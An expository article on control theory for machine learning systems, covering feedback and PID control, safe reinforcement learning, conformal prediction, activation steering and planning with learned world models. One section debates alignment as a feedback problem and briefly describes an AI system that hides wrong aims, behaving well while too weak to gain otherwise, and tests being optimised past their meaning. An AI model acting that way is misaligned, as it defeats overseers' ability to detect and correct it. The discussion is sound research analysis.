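# Control theory as a tool for steering machine learning systems: feedback, optimal control and reachability beyond language models

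## States, inputs and feedback: what control engineering provides

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to choose a changing system's inputs so that it behaves as wanted. Engineers developed it on steam engines, telephone lines and anti-aircraft guns, and they use it today in aircraft, chemical plants, cars and power grids. Researchers have also applied it, with the same basic vocabulary, to trained machine learning systems such as image classifiers, image generators, programs that move robots, and models that predict future camera images.

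### The basic terms

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), the engineer Rudolf Kalman starts from a physical object to be controlled, which engineers call the *plant*. His examples are a car, an aeroplane and a chemical reactor. The *inputs* are the quantities the controller can choose at each moment, such as the settings of the car's accelerator and steering wheel, the positions of the aeroplane's control surfaces, or the heat or material going into the reactor. The *outputs* are the quantities one can measure directly, such as the car's speed or the reactor's temperature.

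The *state* of a system is the smallest set of numbers one must know now to predict what the system will do, given its future inputs. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough, regardless of how the car got there. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes the state as abstract, whereas inputs and outputs have a concrete physical meaning. The output often contains much less information than the state. For example, a speedometer doesn't measure position. An engineer who needs the missing numbers has to reconstruct them from the outputs over time, and a system that allows this is *observable*.

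The *dynamics* are the rule that gives the next state from the present one: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where x is the state, u is the input and w is the *disturbance*, meaning everything that acts on the system but that the controller did not choose, such as a gust of wind or a hill. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012) explains that u stands for *upravlenie*, the Russian word for control. The *controller* is the rule that chooses u. People usually call a controller that a computer has learned from data a *policy*.

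An *open-loop* controller follows a schedule of inputs fixed in advance, like a toaster on a timer. A *closed-loop*, or *feedback*, controller measures the system as it runs and uses the measurements to choose each input, as a thermostat does.

### Why feedback matters: a system with one number

Take a system whose state is a single number x, which ought to be zero, and whose dynamics are

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t).

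Without any input, the state grows by a fifth at every step, so the system is unstable. Suppose an engineer believes x starts at exactly zero and therefore schedules u = 0 throughout. If x actually starts at 0.01, after 50 steps it reaches 0.01 × 1.2^50, or about 91. A better schedule would not have helped, because the same inputs act on both the real system and the planned one. They cancel out of the difference between the two states, which still grows by a fifth per step.

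If the controller now measures x at every step and applies u = −0.7x, the dynamics become x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) − 0.7x(t) = 0.5x(t), and the error halves each time. After ten steps it is about 0.00001. The engineer does not need to know the starting value or the exact dynamics. If the true factor were 1.4 instead of 1.2, the same rule would multiply the error by 0.7 at each step, and the error would still shrink towards zero. The same is true for any factor between −0.3 and 1.7. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on feedback, lists robustness to uncertainty as one of the two key properties of feedback, the other being the power to change a system's natural dynamics. This example shows the second property too, because feedback has made an unstable system stable.

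Feedback also helps against disturbances. A constant push of 0.1 per step would drive the open-loop system to about 4,550 after 50 steps, while the system with feedback would settle at 0.2. Åström and Kumar (2014) write in *Control*, a long survey of the field's history, that feedback is unnecessary without disturbances and uncertainty. That is true in this example, because a good schedule does everything a feedback rule does when the starting value and dynamics are known exactly and there are no pushes.

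FBSwiki lists sensor noise and instability among the dangers of feedback. If the sensor in the example reads 0.1 too high, the controller will hold x at −0.14. If an engineer replaces −0.7 with −2.5, each correction overshoots zero and the state is multiplied by −1.3 at each step, so it swings from one side of zero to the other, 30 per cent further each time.

### From governors to amplifiers

Engineers ran into this kind of instability long before they had a theory of it. The centrifugal governor was introduced in 1745 to keep windmills turning at a constant speed, and James Watt patented a version for the steam engine in 1788. Weights on the shaft swing outward as the engine speeds up, and their movement narrows the steam valve. Åström and Kumar report that England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868.

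In 1868, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell studied how a small disturbance in the speed of a governed machine develops in *On Governors*. The disturbance can grow or shrink, either steadily or while oscillating, and the machine is useful only if it shrinks. Maxwell showed that this requires all the roots of an equation formed from the machine's inertia, its friction and the strength of its governor to have negative real parts. He could work out when this condition holds only for equations up to the third degree. Edward Routh solved the general case in 1877, and Adolf Hurwitz solved it independently by a different method in 1895.

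The paper also contains an early description of too much feedback. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable strength. As the strength increased, regulation became faster, until the governor broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell distinguished governors from what he called moderators, such as Watt's device. A moderator leaves the engine running permanently a little slow under a heavier load, just as the constant push left x at 0.2 instead of zero. The engine returns to exactly the right speed only if the correction keeps building up for as long as the speed is wrong, which engineers now call integral action.

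The next major use of feedback was in telephony. Long lines needed many amplifiers in series, and the slight distortion from each one accumulated. In 1927 Harold Black of Bell Labs proposed building an amplifier with far more gain than necessary and feeding part of its output back to the input in reverse, which lowers the gain but also reduces the distortion. Guarnieri (2017), in *Negative Feedback, Amplifiers, Governors, and More*, reports that Black reduced the distortion in a single amplifier by a factor of 100,000. The patent took nine years, partly because the patent officers doubted that the amplifier would work. They had some reason for doubt, since feedback amplifiers often started to oscillate by themselves, or "sing". In 1932 Harry Nyquist, who was testing the amplifiers with Black, found a criterion for when this happens by following a sine wave around the loop.

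Nyquist's method avoided writing out the differential equations, which was useful because the equations for an amplifier could be of very high order (the order is, roughly, how many numbers the state has). Åström and Kumar quote Hendrik Bode, another Bell Labs engineer, who said that equations of the second, third or fourth order would describe a typical industrial regulator, whereas he had once counted an order of 55 for one of his own amplifiers.

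### Two schools and one interception problem

The Second World War brought the separate trades together, because aiming guns at aircraft needed radar, motors, prediction and feedback all at once. *Optimal control* came after the war. It looks for the best of the many inputs that do the job, judged by time, fuel or some other measure. Pesch and Plail describe how a military problem led two groups to it on opposite sides of the Cold War. Both wanted to find the fastest way to fly a fighter into a favourable position against an attacking aircraft.

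The American group worked at the RAND Corporation, a think tank set up for the US air force. Around 1950, Magnus Hestenes wrote a memorandum there that already separated the state of the aircraft from the pilot's controls and contained an early form of what became the maximum principle. But he came from the calculus of variations and followed its custom of assuming that the controls never reach the limits of their permitted range. In real aircraft they often do, because a rudder turns only so far and the fastest manoeuvre may require turning it all the way.

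The Soviet group handled such limits. Lev Pontryagin, a topologist at the Steklov Institute in Moscow, began meeting members of the air force in 1955. He made the first important step, and in 1956 he published an early version of the result with Vladimir Boltyanskii and Revaz Gamkrelidze. Their first theorem was not correct in general. Gamkrelidze proved that the theorem's condition for optimality is both necessary and sufficient for linear problems. Boltyanskii showed in 1958 that it is only necessary in other cases, meaning that every optimal path satisfies it but a path that satisfies it may not be optimal. Pesch and Plail suggest that the Soviet mathematicians benefited from not knowing the older theory too well.

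Pontryagin's *maximum principle* pairs the state at each moment of a trajectory with a second list of numbers of the same length, the *adjoint*. The adjoint measures how a small change in the state at that moment would change the final value of the quantity being minimised, and it is computed backward from the end of the trajectory. In the 1956 version, which covers least-time problems, the best input at each moment maximises ψ · f(x, u), where ψ is the adjoint and f is the rate of change of the state x under the input u. The backward calculation of the adjoint is closely related to backpropagation, which is used to train neural networks.

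Richard Bellman, also at RAND, took a different route. His principle of optimality, in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1954), holds that whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state in which it leaves the system. This lets one define a *value function* V(x), the best total cost attainable from state x, by the equation

V(x) = minimum over u of [ cost of this step + V(next state) ].

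V provides a feedback rule for every state, which is to look one step ahead and choose the input with the smallest sum. In the lecture slides *Optimal Control Introduction*, Åström calls Pontryagin's method the particle view and Bellman's the wave view. Bellman's equation gives much more than Pontryagin's conditions because it covers all states at once instead of following one trajectory, but the computation it requires becomes very large as the state includes more numbers. With 100 grid points for each number, a table of V has a million entries for a state of three numbers and 10^20 for a state of ten.

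Around 1960, Kalman developed a control theory that started from the state, where the older theory had worked with responses to sine waves. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* defines a state as *controllable* if some input brings it to zero in finite time. In the example above, u = −1.2x does so in a single step. Kalman proved that if a plant's state consists of n numbers and every state is controllable, n steps are enough to bring any state to zero. He also found that the control law that does this in the fewest steps is a feedback law, though he had not assumed feedback in advance. These results hold for linear plants, in which effects add up. Kalman called that assumption "very restrictive but standard", and noted that only fragmentary results existed for nonlinear systems, which include neural networks.

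### Neural networks, generators and world models

A *neural network* is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It computes in layers, the first of which holds the input data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each later layer takes weighted sums of the numbers in the previous layer and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer gives the answer, which might be a probability for each kind of object the photograph could show. A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's answers with the correct ones on a large set of examples and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

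A *diffusion model* uses such a network to generate images, molecules or other samples. In training, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to estimate the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. A *flow model* does much the same with a network that has learned a velocity, so each step moves the unfinished sample a short way in the direction the network gives. In both cases, the state is the unfinished sample. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the state consists of 786,432 numbers, compared with the 55 that Bode remarked on. Many generators work on a compressed version of the image, which still has thousands of numbers.

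A *world model* is a network that predicts what an agent will observe after each action. A robot's world model might take the current camera image and a motor command and predict the next image. Most world models first compress the image into a shorter list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predict how that list will change rather than predicting pixels directly. In control terms, a world model is a set of dynamics learned from recordings instead of derived from physics.

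### Three ways to read a learned model as a controlled system

To treat a learned model as a controlled system, we have to decide what counts as time. There are three sensible choices, and the state and the input depend on which one we use.

| | In training | During computation | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of time | One layer | One layer or one denoising step | One exchange with the world |
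| State | The numbers in the current layer | The numbers in the current layer, or the unfinished sample | The condition of the surroundings, plus any memory the model keeps |
| Input | The weights | A correction added on the way | The model's actions, or whatever overrides them |
| Fixed | The training examples | The weights | Usually the weights |

The training column is the least obvious. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) develops it for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the one before: z(k+1) = z(k) + w(k) Σ(W(k) z(k)). Here z(k) is the content of layer k, W(k) is its matrix of weights, w(k) is a further weight that scales the correction, and Σ is a simple function applied to each number. If k is replaced by t, the formula has the form of a controlled system, with the weights as the input u. It also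 resembles the standard numerical method for solving a differential equation in small steps, so mathematicians can apply continuous-time control theory to networks with many layers.

Training is then a problem of open-loop control. The same weights must take every training example from its starting point to its own target, and the weights in the tenth layer do not change in response to what the earlier layers have done to a particular example. Some newer designs relax this restriction, including what Rodríguez Abella and colleagues call selective state-space models, in which the weights depend on the data passing through.

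After training, the weights become part of the dynamics, and feedback can be applied during the computation. In a diffusion model, for example, a separate program can inspect the partly denoised image after each step, compare it with what the user asked for, and add a correction before the next step. One can also study a network's *reachable set*, which is the set of all outputs it can produce from a given set of input data.

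A deployed model is in a feedback loop if its output affects its later inputs. A robot policy is in one because it receives a camera picture and sends a motor command, which moves the arm and changes the next picture. A program that labels holiday photographs is not, since its label for one photograph does not change the next. In the robot's loop, a small mistake can put the arm where no training example ever had it, the policy makes a worse mistake there, and the error may grow as 0.01 grew to 91. A policy can therefore do very well on recorded data, one picture at a time, and still fail when it runs the robot.

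### The model as plant and the model as controller

Researchers combine control theory with machine learning in two ways, and published work does not always make clear which one it means. In some work, the learned model is the plant (the system being controlled), and researchers design a controller to steer it, for example by correcting a half-finished image. In other work, the learned model is the controller, and the plant is a robot, a car or a drone.

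When the plant is a model, the engineer can read every number in the state without sensor error, run the system again from the same start, and calculate how each number affects the result. Watt had none of these advantages. But the state is large, and success is hard to measure. The speed of a shaft is one number with an obvious right value, whereas scoring whether an image shows a friendly dog usually takes a second learned model. The controller will steer towards whatever that model scores highly, even if the score is wrong, just as the controller with the faulty sensor steered x to −0.14.

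When a model is the controller, the plant is often simple. A dozen numbers may describe a drone's state, and its dynamics are known from physics. But the controller has no formula that a person could analyse. Nobody can tell from a million weights what the policy will do in an untested state, so the engineer has to show that the loop is stable, or stays within safe states, without understanding the controller.

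A robot's world model stands in for the plant while a planning program tries out inputs on it. The robot then carries out the inputs that worked best in the model. Because the planner controls the robot only through the model, every error in the model's predictions acts on the real system as a disturbance.

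## Feedback control: correcting a learned model from measured error

A feedback rule that reacts only to the present error cannot fully cancel a steady disturbance. For example, the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with the rule u = −0.7x settles at 2 instead of zero under a constant push of 1 per step. A somewhat stronger correction would shrink this offset but could not remove it, because canceling a constant push requires a constant input, and the rule produces an input only when x differs from zero.

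### Three terms and the meaning of stability

Engineers usually remove the offset by adding a second term that depends on past errors. Often they add a third that depends on how fast the error is changing. The result is the *PID controller*, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Let e(t) be the error, meaning the desired value (the *set-point*) minus the measured one. The controller applies

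u(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I [e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t−1)] + K_D [e(t) − e(t−1)],

where K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed numbers that engineers call gains.

In the example the set-point is zero and K_P is 0.7. With K_I = 0.1 and no derivative term, the state climbs from zero to 1.65 at the third step, falls to about −0.07 and then settles at zero. By then the errors add up to −10, so the integral term supplies an input of −1, which cancels the push without the engineer needing to know its size.

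With K_I = 0.6, the same loop fails. The state peaks at 1.5, then swings to −1.8, 2.2, −2.6, and so on. This happens because the sum of past errors is still large when the state first returns to zero, so the controller keeps pushing.

A loop is *stable* if the state returns to its resting value after a small disturbance, and *unstable* if the deviation grows. This loop is stable when both roots of z² − 1.5z + 0.5 + K_I = 0 have magnitude less than one, which is the case for K_I between 0 and 0.5. (Maxwell's condition for governors is the continuous-time counterpart.) At K_I = 0.6 the roots have magnitude 1.05, so the swings grow by 5 per cent a step. Adding a derivative term with K_D = 0.5 makes them shrink by about 4 per cent a step instead, because the controller now pushes less when the state is already returning. A K_D above 0.9 makes the loop unstable again. The derivative term also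 reacts to sensor noise, since two consecutive noisy readings differ even when the state hasn't changed.

Nicolas Minorsky analysed this kind of controller in 1922 for the automatic steering of ships, and it now runs in factories, robots and aircraft. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes it as one of the most widely used and studied control techniques. It needs no model of the plant, but the engineer has to choose three numbers and know whether raising the input raises or lowers the output.

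Stability in this sense applies only to something that changes over time. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that most AI systems have been static mappings from an input to an answer, and that recent work on machine learning has instead used "stability" to mean insensitivity to changes in the data. So anyone who wants to put a PID controller around a learned model first has to find a quantity that changes step by step and an error that can be measured at each step.

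### The penalty weight in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program repeatedly runs a policy, adds up the reward, and adjusts the policy's weights to increase it. In the constrained version, the program also adds up a cost, such as a penalty each time a robot touches a hazard, and the average cost per run must stay below a limit d. The usual method trains the policy on reward − λ × cost, where λ is a penalty weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint.

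Nobody knows the right price in advance, so the program adjusts it after each training update:

λ ← λ + K_I (cost − d), but never below zero.

Researchers had derived this rule from optimisation theory, where λ is a *Lagrange multiplier*. Stooke and colleagues recognised it as pure integral control. Each time step is one training update, the state is the policy's weights, the output is the measured cost and the input is λ. This explained why the cost and λ tend to oscillate during training, a quarter of a cycle apart. λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit.

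They therefore added proportional and derivative terms. The derivative term acts only when the cost is rising, so it never slows a fall in cost. They tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots, from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, must reach goals among hazards. In one of the harder tasks for the four-legged robot, the integral rule with K_I = 0.01 made the cost oscillate at all four limits they tried, from 50 to 200. A proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillation, and a derivative term removed the initial overshoot.

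Raising K_I alone to 0.1 also stopped the oscillation, unlike in the one-number example. But λ then jumped between extremes from one update to the next, and the robot earned less reward. The training program scales the reward by 1/(1+λ) and the cost by λ/(1+λ), so when λ is very large, the policy effectively trains on the cost alone. Adding a proportional term kept λ fairly steady, so the policy could keep learning the task at every update.

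Later tests have been less favourable to PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID rule and the integral rule, even after considerable tuning. On a navigation task with a simulated car, the mean cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th-percentile cost was 83 with PID and 64 without.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares the integral rule with a proportional-integral one on four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25. It counts how often the policy exceeded the limit during training after its cost had first fallen to that level.

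| Task | Integral only | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | Never got down to the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

The added term made λ steadier in all four tasks but reduced violations in only two. Spoor and colleagues tried a single pair of gains, both 0.0001, while the step size of their integral rule was 0.035. The method may therefore have failed on the Goal task because these gains made the controller respond too slowly, not because of the form of the rule. Even so, the failure shows that gains that work on one task may not work on another.

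The same study also supports feedback in general. Spoor and colleagues trained policies with many fixed values of λ and picked the best value for each task. The integral rule, which starts without that value, reached the same reward on two tasks and a higher one on the other two. They attribute the difference to the course of training. When λ is adjustable, the policy first learns to collect reward and is then brought back within the limit, whereas a fixed λ restrains it from the start.

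*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *active disturbance rejection control*, which estimates the combined effect of everything unknown about the system from measurements and subtracts it. The method also lowers the cost limit gradually from the untrained policy's starting cost, so that the controller does not overreact to a large initial error. Across four training algorithms and two tasks, policies exceeded the limit for 55 to 81 per cent of training under the integral rule, 45 to 73 per cent under PID and 29 to 71 per cent under the new rule. The new rule had the lowest share in all eight combinations, and PID had a lower share than the integral rule in seven. However, the spread between repeated runs was often large, up to 25 percentage points either way, and several of the differences between PID and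 the integral rule are well within it.

A policy that breaks its limit in 29 per cent of training is no use where a single violation does damage. Spoor and colleagues similarly note that these methods approach the limit in the long run but do not enforce it during training. The methods suit training in simulation, where a crash does no harm and only the finished policy matters.

### Keeping prediction intervals at their stated coverage

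A forecaster often gives a range instead of a single number, such as an interval that should contain tomorrow's electricity demand nine times out of ten. The interval's *coverage* is the share of cases in which it contains the true value. Standard methods for setting the width assume that future data will resemble past data. When that assumption is wrong, coverage can fall far below the stated level.

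Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, treat this as a control problem. Let q be the half-width of the interval around the forecast and α the share of misses the user will accept. After each outcome the program updates

q ← q + η (miss − α),

where "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and η is a step size. With α = 0.1, each miss widens the interval by 0.9η and each hit narrows it by 0.1η. The two balance when one outcome in ten is a miss.

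If the forecast errors never exceed some bound b, the share of misses after T forecasts is guaranteed to differ from α by at most (b + η)/(ηT). For b = 10, η = 1 and 1,000 forecasts, that is 1.1 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, and the user does not have to know b. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this update the proportional part, because the *change* in q is proportional to the latest error. But they also show that q itself is η times the sum of all past errors, so the update acts as the integral action in the simple example and removes a lasting offset for the same reason. Their separate integral term reacts more steeply as the accumulated error grows, and with it the guarantee holds even if the errors have no bound.

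The term they call derivative matches its name only loosely. They train a second model, a "scorecaster", to predict how wrong the first one will be, instead of taking the difference between the last two errors. They tested this on four-week-ahead forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths in California from the combined model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. The forecast intervals were meant to contain the actual number of deaths 80 per cent of the time. Over ten weeks of the winter wave of 2020–21, the original intervals missed eight times, a coverage of 20 per cent. With the controller, the intervals missed three times, a coverage of 70 per cent.

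Much of that improvement came from the scorecaster, which had data from all 50 states and could use the errors in other states to correct the forecast for California. Outcomes came four weeks after the forecasts, so a purely reactive rule would have corrected much of the wave too late. But the scorecaster made the intervals worse for Amazon's share price, where the errors had little pattern left to predict and it mostly added noise. Coverage with the integral term also began to oscillate towards the end of a long series of Google share prices. Angelopoulos and colleagues think this is partly because the term sums over the whole history, so the total can look fine while recent coverage is poor. They suggest summing over a recent window instead.

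*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) keeps the method's proportional and integral terms but drops the scorecaster, because its forecasting model can itself be updated from new data. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (October 2026) extends the approach further.

The guarantee covers only the long-run share of misses, because that is all the controller measures. A forecaster that gave an infinitely wide interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would have perfect 90 per cent coverage, but its intervals would be useless. Something similar happens in practice. When Angelopoulos and colleagues raised the step size of an earlier method, adaptive conformal inference, it kept its coverage on Amazon's share price very close to the target, but it did so by frequently returning infinite intervals.

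### Corrections between the layers of a network

Feedback can also adjust the thousands of numbers inside a network while it computes an answer, rather than a single number outside the model such as price or interval width. Each layer then counts as one time step.

Chen, Li and Zhang applied feedback control to image classifiers in 2021. An attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and the disturbance grows from layer to layer. Their controller compares the numbers in each layer with the patterns that ordinary images produce there, and adds a correction that moves them back towards those patterns. It cannot use the right answer as its set-point, because that is what the classifier is supposed to find. If the altered pixels turn the pattern of an ordinary cat into that of an ordinary dog, the controller therefore measures no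 error and makes no correction.

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies all three PID terms to *activation steering*, which changes a model's output without retraining it. To steer an image generator towards a cyberpunk style, for example, a program runs it on many captions with cyberpunk wording and many without, then averages the activations (the numbers in each layer) for each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, and adding it to the activations pushes the picture towards the style.

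Nguyen and colleagues treat that difference as the error e(k) in layer k, which makes ordinary steering a proportional controller. They prove that this controller leaves an offset when a constant disturbance acts on the layers, just as the constant push left x at 2. Their version adds an integral term, which is the sum of the errors in all earlier layers, and a derivative term, which is the change in error since the previous layer. The integral term removes the part of the disturbance that a change in activations can cancel through the next layer, but no choice of gain removes the rest. They also prove that the derivative term does not increase the first overshoot.

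PID steering was tested mainly on language models, but also on FLUX.1-schnell, an image generator that needs only four denoising steps. The steering directions were computed from 2,048 captions, and images were generated for 512 others, in cyberpunk and steampunk styles, at strengths from 0 to 1. A separate model, CLIP, scored how strongly each image showed the style and how well it still matched its caption. Between strengths of 0.4 and 0.8, PID steering produced more of the style than the proportional method, but its images matched the captions slightly less well. The gain is modest, and some of it may be achievable by increasing the strength of the proportional method, because the sum of earlier differences can make PID steering's push larger.

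The program computes the corrections from averages over the training captions, and the sequential version accounts for how steering the earlier layers changed those averages. It then applies the same fixed corrections to every new image, without measuring whether that image drifts from the style. The method is therefore not quite feedback. In control theory terms, its design is closed-loop, but it runs open-loop when generating images.

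### Whether alignment is a feedback problem

AI safety researchers have debated whether feedback could also keep an AI system *aligned*, meaning that it goes on pursuing what people intend. The question is most pressing for a system that keeps learning after its release, or that helps to build its own successors, because its aims could then drift. An argument put forward in 2025 goes roughly like this:

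1. Each round of learning disturbs the system's values in ways that nobody can predict in detail.
2. Without correction, small deviations compound over many rounds, so no initial training could be precise enough. A spacecraft aimed perfectly at launch and then left alone would miss Mars for the same reason.
3. Feedback makes such precision unnecessary. It tolerates errors in the starting point and in the engineer's model of the system, and the controller can be much simpler than the thing it controls.
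4. Developers have sensors, since they can test the system's behaviour and read every weight and activation.
5. They also have ways to act on it, such as further training or activation steering, and these need only push in a known direction.
6. They can keep delays short by pausing the system between rounds to test and correct it.
7. Some present models are close enough to aligned to serve as a starting point.

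Developers should therefore treat alignment as repeated measurement and correction, and rely less on getting the values exactly right at the start.

Critics mostly accept that feedback would be useful but dispute that AI developers have what it requires. People do not agree on a set-point for an AI system's values, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how far a given model is from one. Being able to read every weight doesn't help much if nobody knows which pattern of weights amounts to a bad intention. Some critics also say the second premise misstates the pessimists' case. In their view, the danger is a system that already has the wrong aims and behaves well only while it is too weak to gain by doing otherwise, rather than a small error that grows. A behavioural test would then show no error until it was too late. A further objection is that control theory would be unnecessary even if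 the measurements existed. Engineers need it because they can act on a plant only through a rudder or a valve, whereas a developer who could measure misalignment could change the weights directly to reduce it.

The experiments with λ count against this last objection. In those experiments, the error is a plain number and the program changes the weights directly. Training still overshot and oscillated, because each update moved the policy only part of the way and the reward kept pushing it in the other direction. Adjusting weights in response to a measured error is already a feedback loop, so it can be unstable.

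The same experiments support the third premise only in part. The integral rule found a good value of λ without being given it, and the argument relies on this ability to work with incomplete knowledge. But the PID gains that worked on one task failed on the next, and a developer with a single continually learning system may not get many attempts at tuning them. The fifth premise holds for λ and for interval width, since raising λ discourages the behaviour it penalises and widening an interval cannot make it miss more often. The premise is much less certain for activation steering, where steering towards one property also changes others.

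None of this helps with choosing the set-point or building the sensor. In these examples, somebody chose the targets, a cost limit of 25 and a miss rate of 10 per cent, and a computer can count hazards and misses without error. The prediction intervals come closest to bearing out the argument, because their guarantee survives any change in the data, but it does so only because checking whether a number fell inside an interval is trivial. For the values of an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a battery of tests, and a feedback loop built on those would drive the test score to its target whether or not the score still measured those values.

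## Optimal control: planning with a learned model of the world

Optimal control replaces the trial and error of tuning a PID controller with a calculation. The engineer writes down a model of the dynamics and a *cost*, a formula that scores every possible course of events, and then computes the inputs that minimize the total cost. These inputs may work badly if the model is inaccurate or the cost doesn't reflect what the engineer wants.

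### The best rule for the one-number system

Take again the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), and let each step cost x² + u². The first term charges for being away from zero and the second for the effort of getting back. With V(x) again standing for the best total cost attainable from x, Bellman's equation for this system reads

V(x) = minimum over u of [ x² + u² + V(1.2x + u) ].

Doubling the starting state and every input doubles every later state and quadruples the cost, which suggests that V(x) = p x² for some number p. The bracket is then smallest where its derivative with respect to u is zero:

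2u + 2p(1.2x + u) = 0, so u = −[1.2p / (1 + p)] x.

Putting this input back into Bellman's equation and dividing by x² leaves an equation for p alone, which engineers call the *Riccati equation*:

p = 1 + 1.44p / (1 + p).

Its positive solution is p = 1.95. The best rule is therefore u = −0.79x, and the state shrinks to 0.41 times its previous size at each step. This controller is called the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) because the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic.

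Starting from x = 1, the optimal rule has a total cost of 1.95. The rule u = −0.7x, which was chosen without any calculation, has a cost of 1.99. Bringing the state to zero in a single step with u = −1.2x raises the cost to 2.44 because it requires a large input. If the engineer multiplies the penalty on inputs by ten, the best gain drops to 0.49. The engineer therefore still has to choose numbers, but they now express how much effort a faster response is worth.

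The same derivation works for a state of many numbers, with matrices in place of 1.2 and p. For a state of ten numbers, the matrix that replaces p has only 55 different entries, so the engineer doesn't need the enormous table of V. This saving depends on linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. For other systems, engineers usually compute one good trajectory at a time, for instance with the maximum principle. Åström mentions a flight test in which an aircraft followed a climb that Arthur Bryson had computed and reached its target height in half the usual time. He also describes a Swedish paper mill that began scheduling production this way in November 1969. The model had ten state variables and nine inputs, and an IBM 1800 computer took about 20 minutes to solve it.

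### Model predictive control

A trajectory computed in advance is open loop, so the real system drifts away from it. *Model predictive control* (MPC) adds feedback by recomputing the trajectory at every step. Each time, the controller measures the state, plans the best inputs over a short horizon and applies only the first of them.

The length of the horizon strongly affects the controller. If the planner for the example system counts only the cost of the next N steps, then with N = 1 it minimises x² + u² and chooses zero input, because a correction reduces the state's cost only one step later. The state then grows by a fifth at every step, however often the controller replans. The gain is 0.6 with N = 2, 0.76 with N = 3, and the full 0.79 with N = 5. The planner can also get the exact gain with a single step if it adds V = 1.95x² for the state in which the plan ends, since V already accounts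 for all later costs.

MPC became popular in industry because it handles limits. For example, a planner can exclude plans that would require a valve to open further than it can. Oil refineries adopted the method in the 1970s, when computers were slow but could keep up because the plants also changed slowly. In a survey published in 2003, Joe Qin and Thomas Badgwell counted more than 4,500 industrial applications. Faster computers later made MPC practical in vehicles, and General Motors has used it since 2018 to control turbocharged engines in production cars. The boosters of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket solve a closely related optimisation problem on board to find a path to the landing pad.

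### The same loop on a learned model

In all these uses, engineers had equations for the plant. A robot that has to push a cup across a cluttered table usually has none, but it may have a world model trained on recordings. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write planning with such a model as an optimal control problem over a finite horizon and solve it by MPC:

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a latent state, and a picture of the goal into another.
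2. The planning program draws a few hundred random action sequences.
3. The world model predicts, step by step, the latent state to which each sequence would lead.
4. The program scores each sequence by the squared distance between its final latent state and that of the goal. It keeps the best ones, draws new sequences around them and repeats the scoring.
5. The robot carries out the first few actions of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

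The search in steps 2 to 4 is the *cross-entropy method*. In the released version of LeWorldModel, it runs for 30 rounds of 300 sequences each and keeps the best 30 from each round, so making a single plan requires simulating 9,000 sequences. Replanning limits the effect of prediction errors, which accumulate because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction.

Manuel Watter and colleagues built an early system of this kind, Embed to Control, in 2015. They trained it to compress images of simple simulated systems, such as a pendulum, into a few numbers whose dynamics were approximately linear around any point. This let them use methods built on the LQR. PlaNet, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in 2019, dropped the linearity and planned with the cross-entropy method instead. It also learned to predict the reward for each task. DINO-WM (2024) uses a picture of the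 goal instead of a reward. Its encoder is an existing image network, DINOv2, and only its predictor, which has about 20 million weights, was trained for the system.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) brought this design to real robot arms. Its encoder had learned from internet video, and its action-conditioned predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The arms were in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings. Planning one action took 16 seconds on a single graphics processor. With Cosmos, a video generator used as the world model, it took four minutes, so picking up an object and putting it elsewhere would have taken over an hour. The camera was not calibrated, and the experimenters had to try several positions by hand to find one that worked.

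In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 types of robot. From the smallest model, with 22 million weights, to the largest, the success rate rose from 30 to 67 per cent for grasping an object and from 2 to 50 per cent for lifting it, but only from 17 to 27 per cent for picking and placing.

Planning can be much faster in simulated tasks. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares planners on four such tasks: pushing a block, moving a two-jointed arm, moving a cube and walking between two rooms. In the paper's new planner, a learned network proposes a first plan, and the search covers only plans close to it. The planner also predicts the end of each candidate plan directly instead of step by step.

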